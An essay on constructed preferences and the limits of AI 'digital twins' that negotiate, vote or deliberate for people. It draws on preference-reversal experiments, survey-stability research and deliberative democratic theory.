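# Constructed preferences and the limits of simulating a person in deliberation

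## The argument and the systems it is aimed at

A simulated person is an AI system that answers questions or argues as one particular individual. Many writers call it a digital twin. Developers usually make one by giving a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a record of what the individual has said, such as survey answers, an interview or old messages. Market researchers use simulated people to guess how customers or voters will react. Some engineers and political theorists would go further and send the simulated person into a negotiation or a public debate in the real one's place. Psychology gives a reason to doubt that this will work. People often have no view ready to report and form one while they are being asked or while they are deciding, which psychologists call a constructed preference. If a person forms a view partly by arguing with others, a copy made before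 the argument may lack that view.

Suppose two neighbours have fallen out over a leaf blower. One runs it at seven on Saturday mornings, and the other, a nurse on night shifts, has left two angry notes. Neither wants to argue in person, so each sends an AI model of themselves to negotiate. The models trade proposals for a few seconds and agree that the blower won't run before ten and the nurse will pay half the price of a quieter one. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, describes agents of roughly this kind in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining took little time, effort or money, and Krier thinks AI agents will make this possible. The agent he imagines has the information that its owner will tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday.

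Suppose the neighbours had talked instead. The man with the blower might have learned about the night shifts, which the notes never mentioned, and offered to wait until the afternoon without asking for money. The nurse might have found that she minded the unanswered notes more than the noise. Neither position appears in anything they had said before. Even if the models reached exactly the terms the neighbours would have reached, one could still object that neither neighbour has given way to the other.

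A static model is a simulated person fitted to data from before the exchange, and its picture of the person's views stays the same throughout. An updating model revises its stance in response to what the other side says. Krier wants something like an updating model, since he writes that an agent's alignment "should follow the principal's own evolution", where the principal is the person the agent works for. But an agent can follow a change in someone's views only after it happens. In a split-second negotiation the nurse has no time to change her views, so her agent either keeps its old picture of her or works out a new one without her. Krier seems to accept the second option, at least for politics, where he imagines agents "instantly aggregating or constructing preferences on emerging issues".

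A model stands in for a person when its output counts as that person's contribution or decision. A forecast of what the person would say or decide does not count in this way. One way to tell the two apart is by what happens when the person disagrees with the output. A wrong forecast commits the person to nothing, but if the model was standing in, the person has to get out of an agreement made on their behalf.

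An election shows the difference at a larger scale. KGOU's *An Oklahoma consulting firm is selling an AI tool* (2026) describes Foundry DST, a tool from the consulting firm Saxum that simulates polls without respondents. In August 2026 it put Mike Mazzei at 50.7% in the Republican runoff for governor, very close to the certified result of 50.28%, though it has missed on other occasions. Even if the estimate had matched the count exactly, it would still have been a forecast, and Mazzei became the nominee because Republicans voted for him.

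### The argument in five steps

1. On many contested questions people have no settled view before they work it out.
2. Exchange with people who disagree helps to form that view.
3. A static model reflects only what the person said before the exchange.
4. So it is not a reliable guide to the view that the exchange would have produced.
5. Even a correct prediction is not the person changing their mind, conceding or coming to find an argument persuasive.

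Steps 1 to 4 make up the predictive claim. Step 5 is the claim about standing.

The predictive claim covers "many" questions, not all. One of Krier's examples is a parent who wants diesel trucks kept off the street because their child has asthma. That parent's view is probably very settled, and a static model could represent it well. The claim is strongest when the person has thought little about the question or the other side knows something the person does not.

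The move from step 3 to step 4 also needs a further assumption, because old data can support a forecast of something new. A doctor with a patient's chart, for example, can often predict the reaction to a drug the patient has never taken. If people respond to opposition in ways that their earlier answers reveal, a model could in principle forecast where an argument will leave them. The predictive claim therefore has to assume that the exchange adds something the earlier record does not settle, as the night shifts do. How often real disagreements include such an addition is an empirical question, and the answer will differ by topic.

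Step 3 as it stands does not apply to an updating model, because such a model takes in what the other side says. But its way of revising still has to come from the person's earlier record or from text by other people, so it may not revise as this person would. Whether it does is harder to check than whether it repeats the person's survey answers.

Either claim could hold without the other. If simulated people predict badly but the nurse has authorised hers to settle, as a client authorises a lawyer, the predictive claim is true. The claim about standing, however, looks at least partly doubtful, because a concession by an authorised agent may count as the client's own. A lawyer's settlement binds the client even if the lawyer misjudges what the client would have said in person. The claim about standing can also hold when the prediction is faultless. A husband of forty years may know for certain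 that his wife would apologise if she were in the room, but his saying so is not her apology.

Because of this independence, a reply to the argument based on better data and better models can address steps 3 and 4 but not step 5. A well-drafted power of attorney can address step 5 but not steps 3 and 4.

### Lazar and Manuali's two objections

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, make a similar case about whole electorates. They review projects that apply language models to democratic politics and sort the uses into four roles: summarising public submissions, aggregating opinions into statements that many people might support, representing individual voters by predicting their judgments, and facilitating discussion. They then assess each role against six values that democracy serves. The value most relevant to simulated people is transformation, the chance to change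 one's political preferences through dealing with other citizens. Lazar and Manuali argue that when such dealings bring people closer together, they make possible "a genuine form of collective self-determination" as well as stability.

They think nobody can yet build an AI representative that reliably tracks a person's judgments, but they begin by setting that problem aside and asking what would follow if someone could. Elected politicians often represent their voters poorly, and a good agent might represent those voters more faithfully with little effort on their part, so they call the experiment worth running.

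Lazar and Manuali raise two objections to projects that rely heavily on trained representatives. The first is that these projects treat people's preferences as fundamentally static, because they extrapolate from an initial survey and give participants no opportunity to update their positions. Lazar and Manuali think "some kind of multi-turn design" could repair this. The second objection, which they regard as more fundamental, is that people have no opportunity to change their preferences by engaging with those who disagree with them.

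The proposed repair could mean two things. A system might go back to the voter after each round, report what the other side had argued, and ask again. Or the model might revise its own stance without consulting the voter. The first fits the complaint better, because the complaint is that *participants* get no chance to update, and a model that updates without consulting them improves the forecast at most.

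The more fundamental objection rests partly on the predictive claim and partly on the claim about standing, because Lazar and Manuali give two reasons for valuing the encounter. The first is that it yields outcomes that reflect people's better-considered preferences. A sufficiently good predictor could deliver those outcomes too, so this reason is only as strong as the predictive claim. The second is that it is valuable in its own right to see the matter from an opponent's side and to adjust one's preferences "through a process that you associate with that exchange", and a forecast cannot provide this, however accurate it is.

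Even so, step 5 is only the claim that a certain act has not taken place, whereas Lazar and Manuali argue that people lose something worth having when it doesn't. Someone could accept step 5 and not mind that nobody conceded anything, because the leaf blower is quiet. Showing what is wrong with that response requires an argument about value.

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated*, which draws on Lazar and Manuali's survey, makes an argument of this kind. It distinguishes two purposes of civic life, aggregating preferences into decisions and forming citizens, and places nearly all work on AI and democracy under aggregation. Its best example is Tocqueville's defence of the jury. Tocqueville granted that juries are slower than judges and more likely to err on points of law, but he valued them for what serving does to the jurors. On that view, sending a perfect copy of a juror to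 the jury room would defeat much of the purpose, even if the law treated the copy's verdict as the juror's own. The argument from formation therefore does not depend on step 5.

A fair reply is that this objection compares AI representatives with an encounter that most citizens never have. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi 2025) proposes an AI delegate for every citizen to vote on every piece of legislation, and points out that people now vote every couple of years and leave the rest to politicians. Lazar and Manuali themselves doubt that deliberation with AI support would transform many preferences under realistic conditions, where partisan groups dominate discussion and people's material interests are at stake. A delegate that votes on an obscure bill probably doesn't replace any conversation its owner would have had. The objection is much stronger for the two neighbours at the garden fence,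 who could easily have met.

Lazar and Manuali also suspect that deliberation among agents would leave out some of what makes political argument informative. Adversarial politics reveals hidden information, and occasionally someone proposes an idea that is more than a compromise between existing opinions. They allow that designers might one day build a virtual political sphere that does both. Until then, their suspicion supports step 4's assumption that argument produces material the earlier record does not contain.

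### The systems in 2026

Augmented democracy is the research programme closest to the argument's target. The physicist César Hidalgo introduced the idea in 2018, proposing software agents that would let citizens take part more often and on more specific questions than an election allows. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes digital twins that combine a citizen's previously expressed preferences with political context. In one study, he and his co-authors used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. They fine-tuned six language models on some of those choices and tested them on the rest. The models predicted better than a rule that assumes every left-wing voter supports all of Lula's proposals, which shows that they picked up something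 beyond party lines. But these models are static, and the test could not show what a volunteer would have thought after an hour with someone from the other camp.

Another chapter of the thesis builds agents from the legislative records of Swiss lawmakers and has the agents deliberate with one another over several turns. This does not require the lawmakers themselves to listen to anyone.

Other proposals go further towards having agents stand in for people. *Agora* (2026) credits Jarrett and colleagues with formalising language agents that can "stand in for individuals" in collective decisions. The subtitle of *Habermolt* (2026) is "Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives". Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, envisions agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate for people while "continuously aligning to our preferences". Lavi's delegates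 would vote, though their owners could decide how much freedom to give them and step in on particular matters. The option to step in partly answers the claim about standing, if owners use it.

The commercial market mostly sells forecasts. Simile, a Silicon Valley start-up, interviews real people and builds "digital clones" of them for clients to question. HotNews.ro's *O companie AI inspirată de „The Sims” are o idee îndrăzneață* reports that Simile has raised $100 million and that an executive at the pharmacy chain CVS Health already questions its simulated people. According to Mediafax's *Un startup din Silicon Valley vrea să înlocuiască sondajele de opinie*, Simile also works with the polling company Gallup to simulate the public's answers on policy. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, describes a British firm, Prime Radiant, whose tools for a mayoral election would suggest to canvassers,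 street by street, which topics to raise. The firm can update its underlying model daily, which keeps the data fresh but differs from revising a view because of what a canvasser says on the doorstep.

The predictive claim is the relevant one for these uses, and people in the trade already make versions of it. Fintan Smith, a pollster whom Key interviewed, thinks simulated respondents might work for routine market tracking but could fail on anything novel, such as party leaders campaigning in chicken costumes. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab would let parties use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming but not to decide on an alliance. His guidelines also rule out using them to learn how people make sense of politics, because they miss the silences and embarrassment through which a real group works out what it means.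 Greenwood (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters*, likewise accepts that synthetic respondents may make useful predictions but holds that they differ fundamentally from human beings.

However, forecasts are sometimes treated as more than forecasts. In March 2026 the news site Axios published a figure for how many people trust their doctors and nurses. As Key recounts, the figure came from Aaru, a company that polls AI-generated personas, and the article did not at first label it as simulated. Readers had good reason to think real people had been polled. Aaru also boasts that campaigns use its technology "to select candidates for office". The output is still formally a prediction, but this use comes close to replacing party members' role in choosing candidates.

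*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports an experiment that compared taking part in a discussion with being represented in one. In it, 746 people helped to draw up a budget for AI safety in three ways: by joining a discussion with AI agents, by having an agent represent them in a discussion among agents, and by giving their input to a single AI system that reasoned alone. They preferred joining in to having a representative, and preferred having a representative to using the single system. Their own policy views shifted significantly under every process, but more when they took part directly than when an agent represented them. The smaller shift under delegation gives some support to Lazar and Manuali. However, the people who took part directly were arguing with AI agents, so the experiment does not show what a human opponent would have added.

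## How preferences are constructed, and which ones are not

Most of the direct evidence for step 1 of the argument comes from experiments in which people chose between small gambles or imaginary jobs. Those choices are very different from a quarrel over a leaf blower, and even more different from a vote on taxes, so the results may not apply to politics.

Economists usually assume that a person comes to a decision with a ranking of the options already in mind. If so, equivalent ways of asking about their preferences should reveal the same ranking, a requirement called procedure invariance. Measuring weight meets a similar requirement, since comparing two suitcases on a balance and weighing each on a scale give the same answer about which is heavier. To learn which of two bets a person prefers, one can ask them to pick one, or ask for the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone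 who picks the first bet should also want more money for it than for the second.

### The casino gambles

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews the experiments that cast doubt on this requirement. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Players saw pairs of bets in chips worth 25 cents each. One typical pair had a safe bet, which the experimenters called the P bet because of its high probability of winning, and a long shot, which they called the $ bet because of its large payoff:

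- The P bet paid 12 chips with probability 11/12 and otherwise cost the player 24.
- The $ bet paid 79 chips with probability 2/12 and otherwise cost the player 5.

The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays. Here it is the same for both:

- P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips
- $ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9 chips

A player could therefore sensibly prefer either bet, and players chose the two about equally often. Later they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The $ bet got the higher price about 88% of the time. Among the players who had chosen the P bet, 87% put a higher price on the $ bet, a pattern psychologists call a preference reversal.

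A preference reversal can cost a person money. Suppose a player prefers the P bet but values it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 12. An experimenter can sell her the $ bet for 12 chips, offer to swap it for the P bet, which she likes better, and then buy the P bet back for 8. She has lost 4 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people who kept to this pattern, as some did, could keep losing money this way.

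The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that the effect threatened their discipline's theory of choice. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they tried to eliminate it with experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They considered thirteen possible objections, including that people might behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. The reversals remained even when Grether and Plott offered special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent between the bets, controlled for the order of the tasks and had economists run the sessions. Another economist, Reilly, later lowered the rate of reversals somewhat by putting the money on a desk in front of each participant and raising the possible losses.

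A reversal could arise in two ways. The person's preferences might run in a circle, so that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which economists call intransitivity. Or choosing and pricing might simply draw different rankings from the same person, so that procedure invariance fails. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated the two by adding a sure sum of money to the options. Take the player who chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices them at 8 and 12 chips, and offer her 10 chips as an alternative to each. Her answers show what went wrong:

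| What she prefers | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The $ bet to 10 chips, and 10 chips to the P bet | Her preferences run in a circle |
| 10 chips to either bet | She priced the $ bet too high |
| Either bet to 10 chips | She priced the P bet too low |
| The P bet to 10 chips, and 10 chips to the $ bet | She mispriced both |

Between 40 and 50% of responses showed a reversal, as in earlier experiments. Only about 10% of the reversal patterns were intransitive, and the other 90% came from failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the patterns. Overpricing here means setting a price higher than the person's own choices would support. The method doesn't establish that the choices, rather than the prices, reveal what the person really wants.

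This supports step 1 of the argument more than inconsistency alone would. Someone with circular preferences might just be confused, but most of these people made coherent choices and gave coherent prices, and the choices implied a different ranking from the prices. If they already had a ranking in their heads, at least one of the two procedures failed to measure it.

### How people build an answer

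Slovic and his colleagues attribute the overpricing to scale compatibility, which means that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone who has to name a price for the $ bet starts from the 79-chip prize, because both are amounts of money. They then adjust downwards for the poor odds and the possible loss. The adjustment is rough and usually too small, so the price stays close to the prize. Choosing between the bets doesn't require naming an amount of money, so the odds count for more.

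If compatibility explains preference reversals, they should become rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two at a good restaurant, and the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. So compatibility explains a good part of the effect but apparently not all of it. Reversals also occur without gambles. When Tversky and his colleagues offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

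Query theory explains preferences by the order in which people recall reasons. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan set it out in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), a study of why people ask more money for a mug they own than non-owners would take instead of a mug. They propose that people judging the mug silently ask themselves a series of questions, such as what is good about having it and what they could do with the money. Answers to the first question come easily and make answers to the next harder to recall. Owners start with reasons to keep the mug and non-owners with reasons to prefer the cash, so the two groups value it differently. When the experimenters had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the difference largely disappeared.

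The third explanation, constraint satisfaction, is that each of a person's attitudes pushes them towards one option, while the emerging decision changes the attitudes in turn, until they fit together. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to imagine looking for a job in marketing and to rate features such as a private office or a long commute. The students then chose between two offers. One paid $800 above the industry average and gave more holiday, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The other paid $600 below the average and gave little holiday, but came with a private office and an 18-minute commute.

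Immediately after choosing, the students rated the features again, and their ratings had shifted to favour the job they had picked. The importance they gave to that job's weak points fell from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 8. Earlier experiments by the same group suggest that most of this shift happens before the decision, so people aren't merely justifying their choice afterwards.

A week later, the students' ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to their starting levels, but the importance they gave to the chosen job's weak points had only partly recovered, rising to 4.75. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, three of the four groups returned to their starting ratings within 10 to 15 minutes. The fourth group, the students who chose the better-paid job, still held their shifted attitudes, and Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for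 this.

A model of the students based on a survey taken just after their decision would have included attitudes that many of them had dropped fifteen minutes later. But the shifts exaggerated the students' existing leanings rather than reversing them, so a static model could have used the first set of ratings to help predict which job a student would take. No one argued with the students or stood to gain from their choice. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to the person or when the decision keeps coming up, as it would in a dispute with a neighbour.

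### Noise, self-ignorance and change of mind

Tversky and Thaler, whom Slovic quotes, compare views about preferences to three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says they are nothing until he calls them. Constructed preferences are like the last umpire's pitches. But inconsistent answers also have other causes, and better data can fix some of those more easily.

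Noise is random error around a view that the person holds. A commuter who thinks the buses are fairly good may give them 6 out of 10 one week and 7 the next, because she doesn't care about the difference. Such errors go in both directions, and averaging many answers reduces them. The casino reversals mostly went one way. Of the players who chose the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher. Players chose the two bets about equally often and 88% of all prices favoured the $ bet, so roughly one in ten of those who chose the $ bet must have priced the P bet higher. Noise still seems to play some part. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to random choice together with the way the experimenter asks for the response.

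People can also be wrong about their own preferences. A man tells his friends that he would love to retire to the country, but for years he has cut short every weekend he spends there. He has a stable preference for the city but misreports it. Experiments on choice blindness have found that people sometimes even defend an answer they never gave. A model trained only on what this man says will repeat his mistake, while one that also has his travel records might correct it.

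A preference that simply changes over time is a different case. A woman opposes a lower speed limit on her road, then supports it two years later, when her son starts walking to school. At either time, she would have told a pollster and a friend the same thing. A model of her built when she opposed the limit is outdated two years later, and a new interview would fix that.

People's preferences show signs of being constructed when their answers vary systematically with how a question is asked and nothing else has changed. Collecting newer answers to the same form of the question, or averaging them, does not remove that form's influence. In a single case, however, it can be very hard to tell whether someone has constructed a preference or already had it. When the nurse in the leaf-blower dispute finds, as she talks, that the unanswered notes bother her more than the noise, she may be noticing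 a resentment she has had for weeks, or she may be forming it as she listens to her neighbour. Experimenters can vary the procedure and compare groups, but nobody can run her conversation twice. Researchers face the same difficulty with the changes of opinion they record at deliberative polls, where a sample of citizens meets to discuss policy.

The predictive claim depends only partly on settling this. If the nurse had resented the silence for weeks and never told anyone, a model built from her earlier statements would miss her resentment, just as it would miss a view she formed on the spot. But a hidden view may leave traces, perhaps in the wording of the second note, and a good enough model might find them.

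### Discovered preferences

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, in which people have consistent preferences but learn what they are "through a process of reflection and practice". On this view, reversals do not show that people lack a prior ranking, and the casino players would be making mistakes from inexperience. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) describes a related reading, in which such anomalies are errors in what people state and leave the standard theory intact. Braga and Starmer also distinguish learning how a market or a questionnaire works from learning one's own tastes, and only the second is discovery in Plott's sense.

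Evidence supports the hypothesis. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1996, *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*) put people in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. According to Slovic, these conditions finally eliminated the reversals, though Collins and James say only that Cox and Grether made them less frequent. Trading alone had not been enough, since Knez and Smith still saw reversals when their participants traded bets in an experimental market.

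But we would also expect this result if people had no ranking to discover. Anyone who loses money every time they contradict themselves will learn to stop, whether or not they had an earlier preference to go back to. A better test is whether people end up with the same preferences whatever market they pass through. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ran a test of this kind in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003) and found that people's bids tended to move towards the price they had seen in the previous round. That looks more like the market shaping what people want than revealing it. The title of Braga, Humphrey and Starmer's 2009 paper, *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, also fits badly with steady progress towards a hidden ranking.

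The two camps are closer than this suggests. Sugden (2024) points out in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Kahneman rejected Plott's hypothesis, even though he and Tversky had argued in their paper on prospect theory that people would normally correct their departures from the standard theory if they could. Plott concedes in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

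A middle position, probably the nearest to the truth for consumer goods, is that people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and have more stable ones later. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) gives the example of a parent buying a first pushchair, who isn't sure whether a heavy one is better because it's steadier or worse because it's harder to steer. A parent who has pushed a heavy one for a year knows what she wants.

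To watch preferences form, Hoeffler and Ariely needed something people had no existing taste for, so they used unpleasant noises. Each noise had a volume, a length and a number of points that counted towards the listener's pay. The 84 students began in one of four ways. Some only read descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others made easy choices, in which one noise was clearly better, and the rest made hard choices that involved trade-offs. Everyone then chose between new noises 45 times and divided 100 points among them. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student had chosen a noise over one that later received more of these 100 points.

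Students became more consistent as they made more choices. Among those who had heard the noises beforehand, violations fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine. Students who had started with easy choices were the most sure of their preferences, but they were not more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices stabilise preferences. The evidence for that is weaker than for the effect of experience in general, because the total number of violations did not differ significantly between the groups. The fall in violations could also have occurred if the students' tastes had merely drifted, because the last choices came just before the final ratings and so would have matched them better.

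Even if Hoeffler and Ariely are right, their account supports a static model of the experienced parent but gives little support to a model of the first-time buyer. It also doesn't show that the experienced parent discovered a preference she had before she owned a pushchair. She may instead have constructed one and kept it, which would be enough to make her predictable from then on.

Most political questions offer little of the experience that stabilised preferences in these experiments. The students heard every noise they chose, 45 times over. A citizen who favours a new zoning rule may wait years to see its effects, if it passes at all, and will then have trouble separating them from everything else that changed. The feedback and the penalties are mostly missing too, except perhaps when an opponent points out that two of the citizen's positions are inconsistent.

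### From gambles to political and moral opinion

Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, including those involving surgery, careers and the environment. In an experiment that comes close to a real policy decision, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of the choices inferred from those numbers favoured the programme that saved more lives.

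The difference again depends on the task. People making a choice look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is a good one that they can give without embarrassment. People filling in a missing number have to trade lives against money. Irwin and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer. They predicted that people would choose the air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of participants did both. Two governments could therefore claim public support for opposite policies if one asked citizens to choose between programmes and the other asked what each programme was worth.

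Both examples, however, ask people about trade-offs they had probably never considered, and ordinary political opinions might be firmer. Political scientists have argued about this since Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

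Converse found that on one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business, people's answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as they predicted those from 1958. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have weakened the link. He concluded that a minority held a firm opinion while the rest answered more or less at random, and he called the random answers "nonattitudes".

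John Zaller offered a less bleak account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people have a mixture of reasons for leaning one way or the other on an issue. When an interviewer asks for an opinion, they sample the reasons that come to mind first and answer with a rough average. Recent news or the wording of the question changes the sample and so changes the answer. This account is close to query theory. It treats political opinions as constructed but not empty, because people already have the reasons before the interview and form the opinion from them during it.

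Christopher Achen thought the instability came mainly from the questions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) he reanalysed Converse's interviews on the assumption that each answer is a true attitude plus random error. A simplified version of the calculation shows why he and Converse could disagree about the same figures. Let the reliability of a question be the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in attitude. The correlation one observes between two interviews is then the reliability multiplied by the stability of the attitude itself. If changes in attitude accumulate from one interview to the next, stability from the first to the third is the product of the stabilities of the two intervals, and so:

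reliability = (correlation of 1 and 2 × correlation of 2 and 3) ÷ correlation of 1 and 3

Suppose all three correlations are 0.4. The reliability is then 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 0.4, and the stability of the attitude between the first two interviews is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. On these assumptions, nobody's attitude changed, and answers varied only because the question measured attitudes badly. The pattern that led Converse to infer nonattitudes therefore fits perfectly stable attitudes equally well.

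If Converse was right, the answers of uneducated and uninterested people should have contained the most error. Achen also found that such characteristics explained little of the error, which suggested to him that it came from vague questions rather than vague opinions. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, so that the random errors would largely cancel out. Stability rose with the number of questions until it approached that of party loyalty. For example, if answers to a single question correlate at 0.4 over time and the attitude behind them doesn't change, the average of ten equally good questions will correlate at about 0.87.

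This is strong evidence that people have stable general outlooks, and it makes Converse's picture of a public that mostly guesses hard to maintain. But the averages do not refute Zaller. If each answer draws on a different few of a person's reasons, then averaging many answers comes close to averaging all the reasons, and that overall balance could be very stable even though the person constructs every answer. Achen's "error" and Zaller's "sampling" may often refer to the same thing.

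The difference between a stable average and a stable answer matters a great deal for simulating people. A model given a hundred of someone's survey answers could probably estimate their general position on economic policy well, because errors in the individual answers cancel out. But a deliberation usually has to settle one particular question, such as whether a town should sell a piece of land, and a prediction about a single answer doesn't benefit from that averaging.

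Moral opinion seems to be mixed in the same way. In *Plus ça change...* (1979), Converse and Gregory Markus reported that views on moral issues such as abortion and marijuana were considerably more stable than views on most other policies. But judgments about unfamiliar moral cases can depend partly on the order in which people read them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found this effect in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), using cases such as killing one person to save five, and professional philosophers were affected no less than everyone else. If years of practice don't remove the effect, Plott's hypothesis looks doubtful for moral judgment, though the cases were invented and the philosophers may still have stable views on issues such as abortion.

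### Which views step 1 covers

Step 1 therefore holds for many opinions, but not all. It is weakest for party loyalty, general positions on economic policy, and moral issues that a person has lived with for years. It also does not cover people with direct, repeated experience of the matter, such as the parent who objects to diesel trucks. It fits best when a question is specific, new to the person, and requires a trade-off they have never had to make between things they care about. Many items on a council's agenda are like that, and so are most first disputes between neighbours. In a dispute over noise, for example, neither neighbour had any reason to decide how much quiet is worth until the noise started.

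Even within this class, a constructed preference may be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals before they looked for them. They had noticed that the prices people set follow the size of the payoffs while their choices follow the odds, so they expected that some pairs of bets would lead people to contradict themselves. A forecaster who knew this rule and guessed that any given casino player would put the higher price on the $ bet would have been right about 88% of the time. That forecast relies only on the question and the rule, and knowing that the player had chosen the P bet would not have improved it, since the figure for those players was 87%.

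In other cases the record does help. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (2010), David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber offered nearly 900 Americans products such as airline tickets with a surcharge for carbon emissions, which they called a tax for some people and an offset for others. The label made little difference to Democrats, but Republicans and independents were much less willing to pay the surcharge when it was called a tax. Hardisty and his colleagues use query theory to explain this, arguing that the word "tax" makes many Republicans think of the objections first. A static model that included a person's party could therefore predict how they would respond to each label, even if they had never thought about carbon surcharges.

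Even if people construct a preference, the evidence from psychology does not show that a model fitted beforehand will get it wrong. The forecasts in these experiments worked because the experimenters knew exactly what they were going to ask and in what words. A forecaster would know less about what will be said in a doctor's surgery. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work Slovic discusses, argues that a doctor who explains the options helps construct the patient's preference, so that it depends partly on what the doctor decides to mention. A forecaster would therefore need a model of the doctor as well as the patient. In an argument between neighbours, the forecaster would also have to predict how each neighbour would respond to the other's last remark.

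## What disagreement with others does to people's views

The gamblers in Las Vegas and the students who rated job offers formed their preferences without anyone arguing with them. Step 2 of the argument rests on the assumption that discussion with people who disagree helps to form a person's view. Political philosophers have defended versions of this idea since the 1980s, and researchers have tested it by gathering strangers for a few days to discuss crime, the euro or nuclear power. People's views clearly change at these events, but it is much less clear that disagreement is the cause.

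### The market and the forum

*The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) compares rival pictures of democracy. In social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies voting rules, politics resembles a market. Citizens arrive with fixed rankings of a fixed set of options and vote in secret, and a rule combines their rankings into a decision. If politics were only this, all it would need from a person is an accurate record of their rankings, which a static model could in principle supply.

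Elster thinks such rankings are an unreliable basis, because people adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, so by his own ranking he loses nothing when someone else eats them. Elster also thinks we can leave shoppers' tastes alone only if their purchases mainly affect themselves. A vote affects other people, who may fairly object if it comes from spite or blind conformity.

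In the forum, by contrast, citizens change their preferences by debating in public. Elster presents this as a simplified version of Jürgen Habermas's theory. A speaker in a public debate can't argue for a policy by saying it would benefit him, so he has to appeal to the common good, perhaps insincerely at first. In this theory, speakers who keep praising the common good eventually come to care about it. Elster compares this to Pascal's claim that people who act as if they believe in God will end up believing. He is largely sympathetic to the theory, but he points out that people with something to gain often sincerely adopt an economic theory that makes their own gain seem necessary for everyone's prosperity.

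The French political theorist Bernard Manin gave the forum its best-known defence in a 1985 essay. He argued that a decision gets its legitimacy from the process in which people form their wills, not from the wills they had beforehand. This seems to support step 2 strongly, though Manin expected little from conversation, as Niesen (2025) explains in *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin*. His model was the assembly of ancient Athens, where orators attacked each other's proposals before an audience that then voted. The orators weren't trying to change each other's minds, and the listeners didn't need to discuss anything among themselves. Debate gave each listener the material to convince himself. If a proposal had no opponents, Manin thought someone should invent them, as the Catholic Church did when it appointed a devil's advocate.

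Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) ties legitimacy to what free and equal people could agree on after reasoning together. The word "could" might allow one person to work out the answer without any actual discussion. Habermas rejects that approach in his essay on discourse ethics, where he argues that people must test a norm in a real dialogue among those it affects. He was criticizing John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own place in society, which a philosopher can carry out alone. Habermas gives two reasons. First, nobody else has the last word on a person's interests, so a lone thinker can't settle them for other people. Second, people describe their interests in terms they share with others, and those descriptions can be mistaken or self-serving, so a lone thinker needs others to correct his own.

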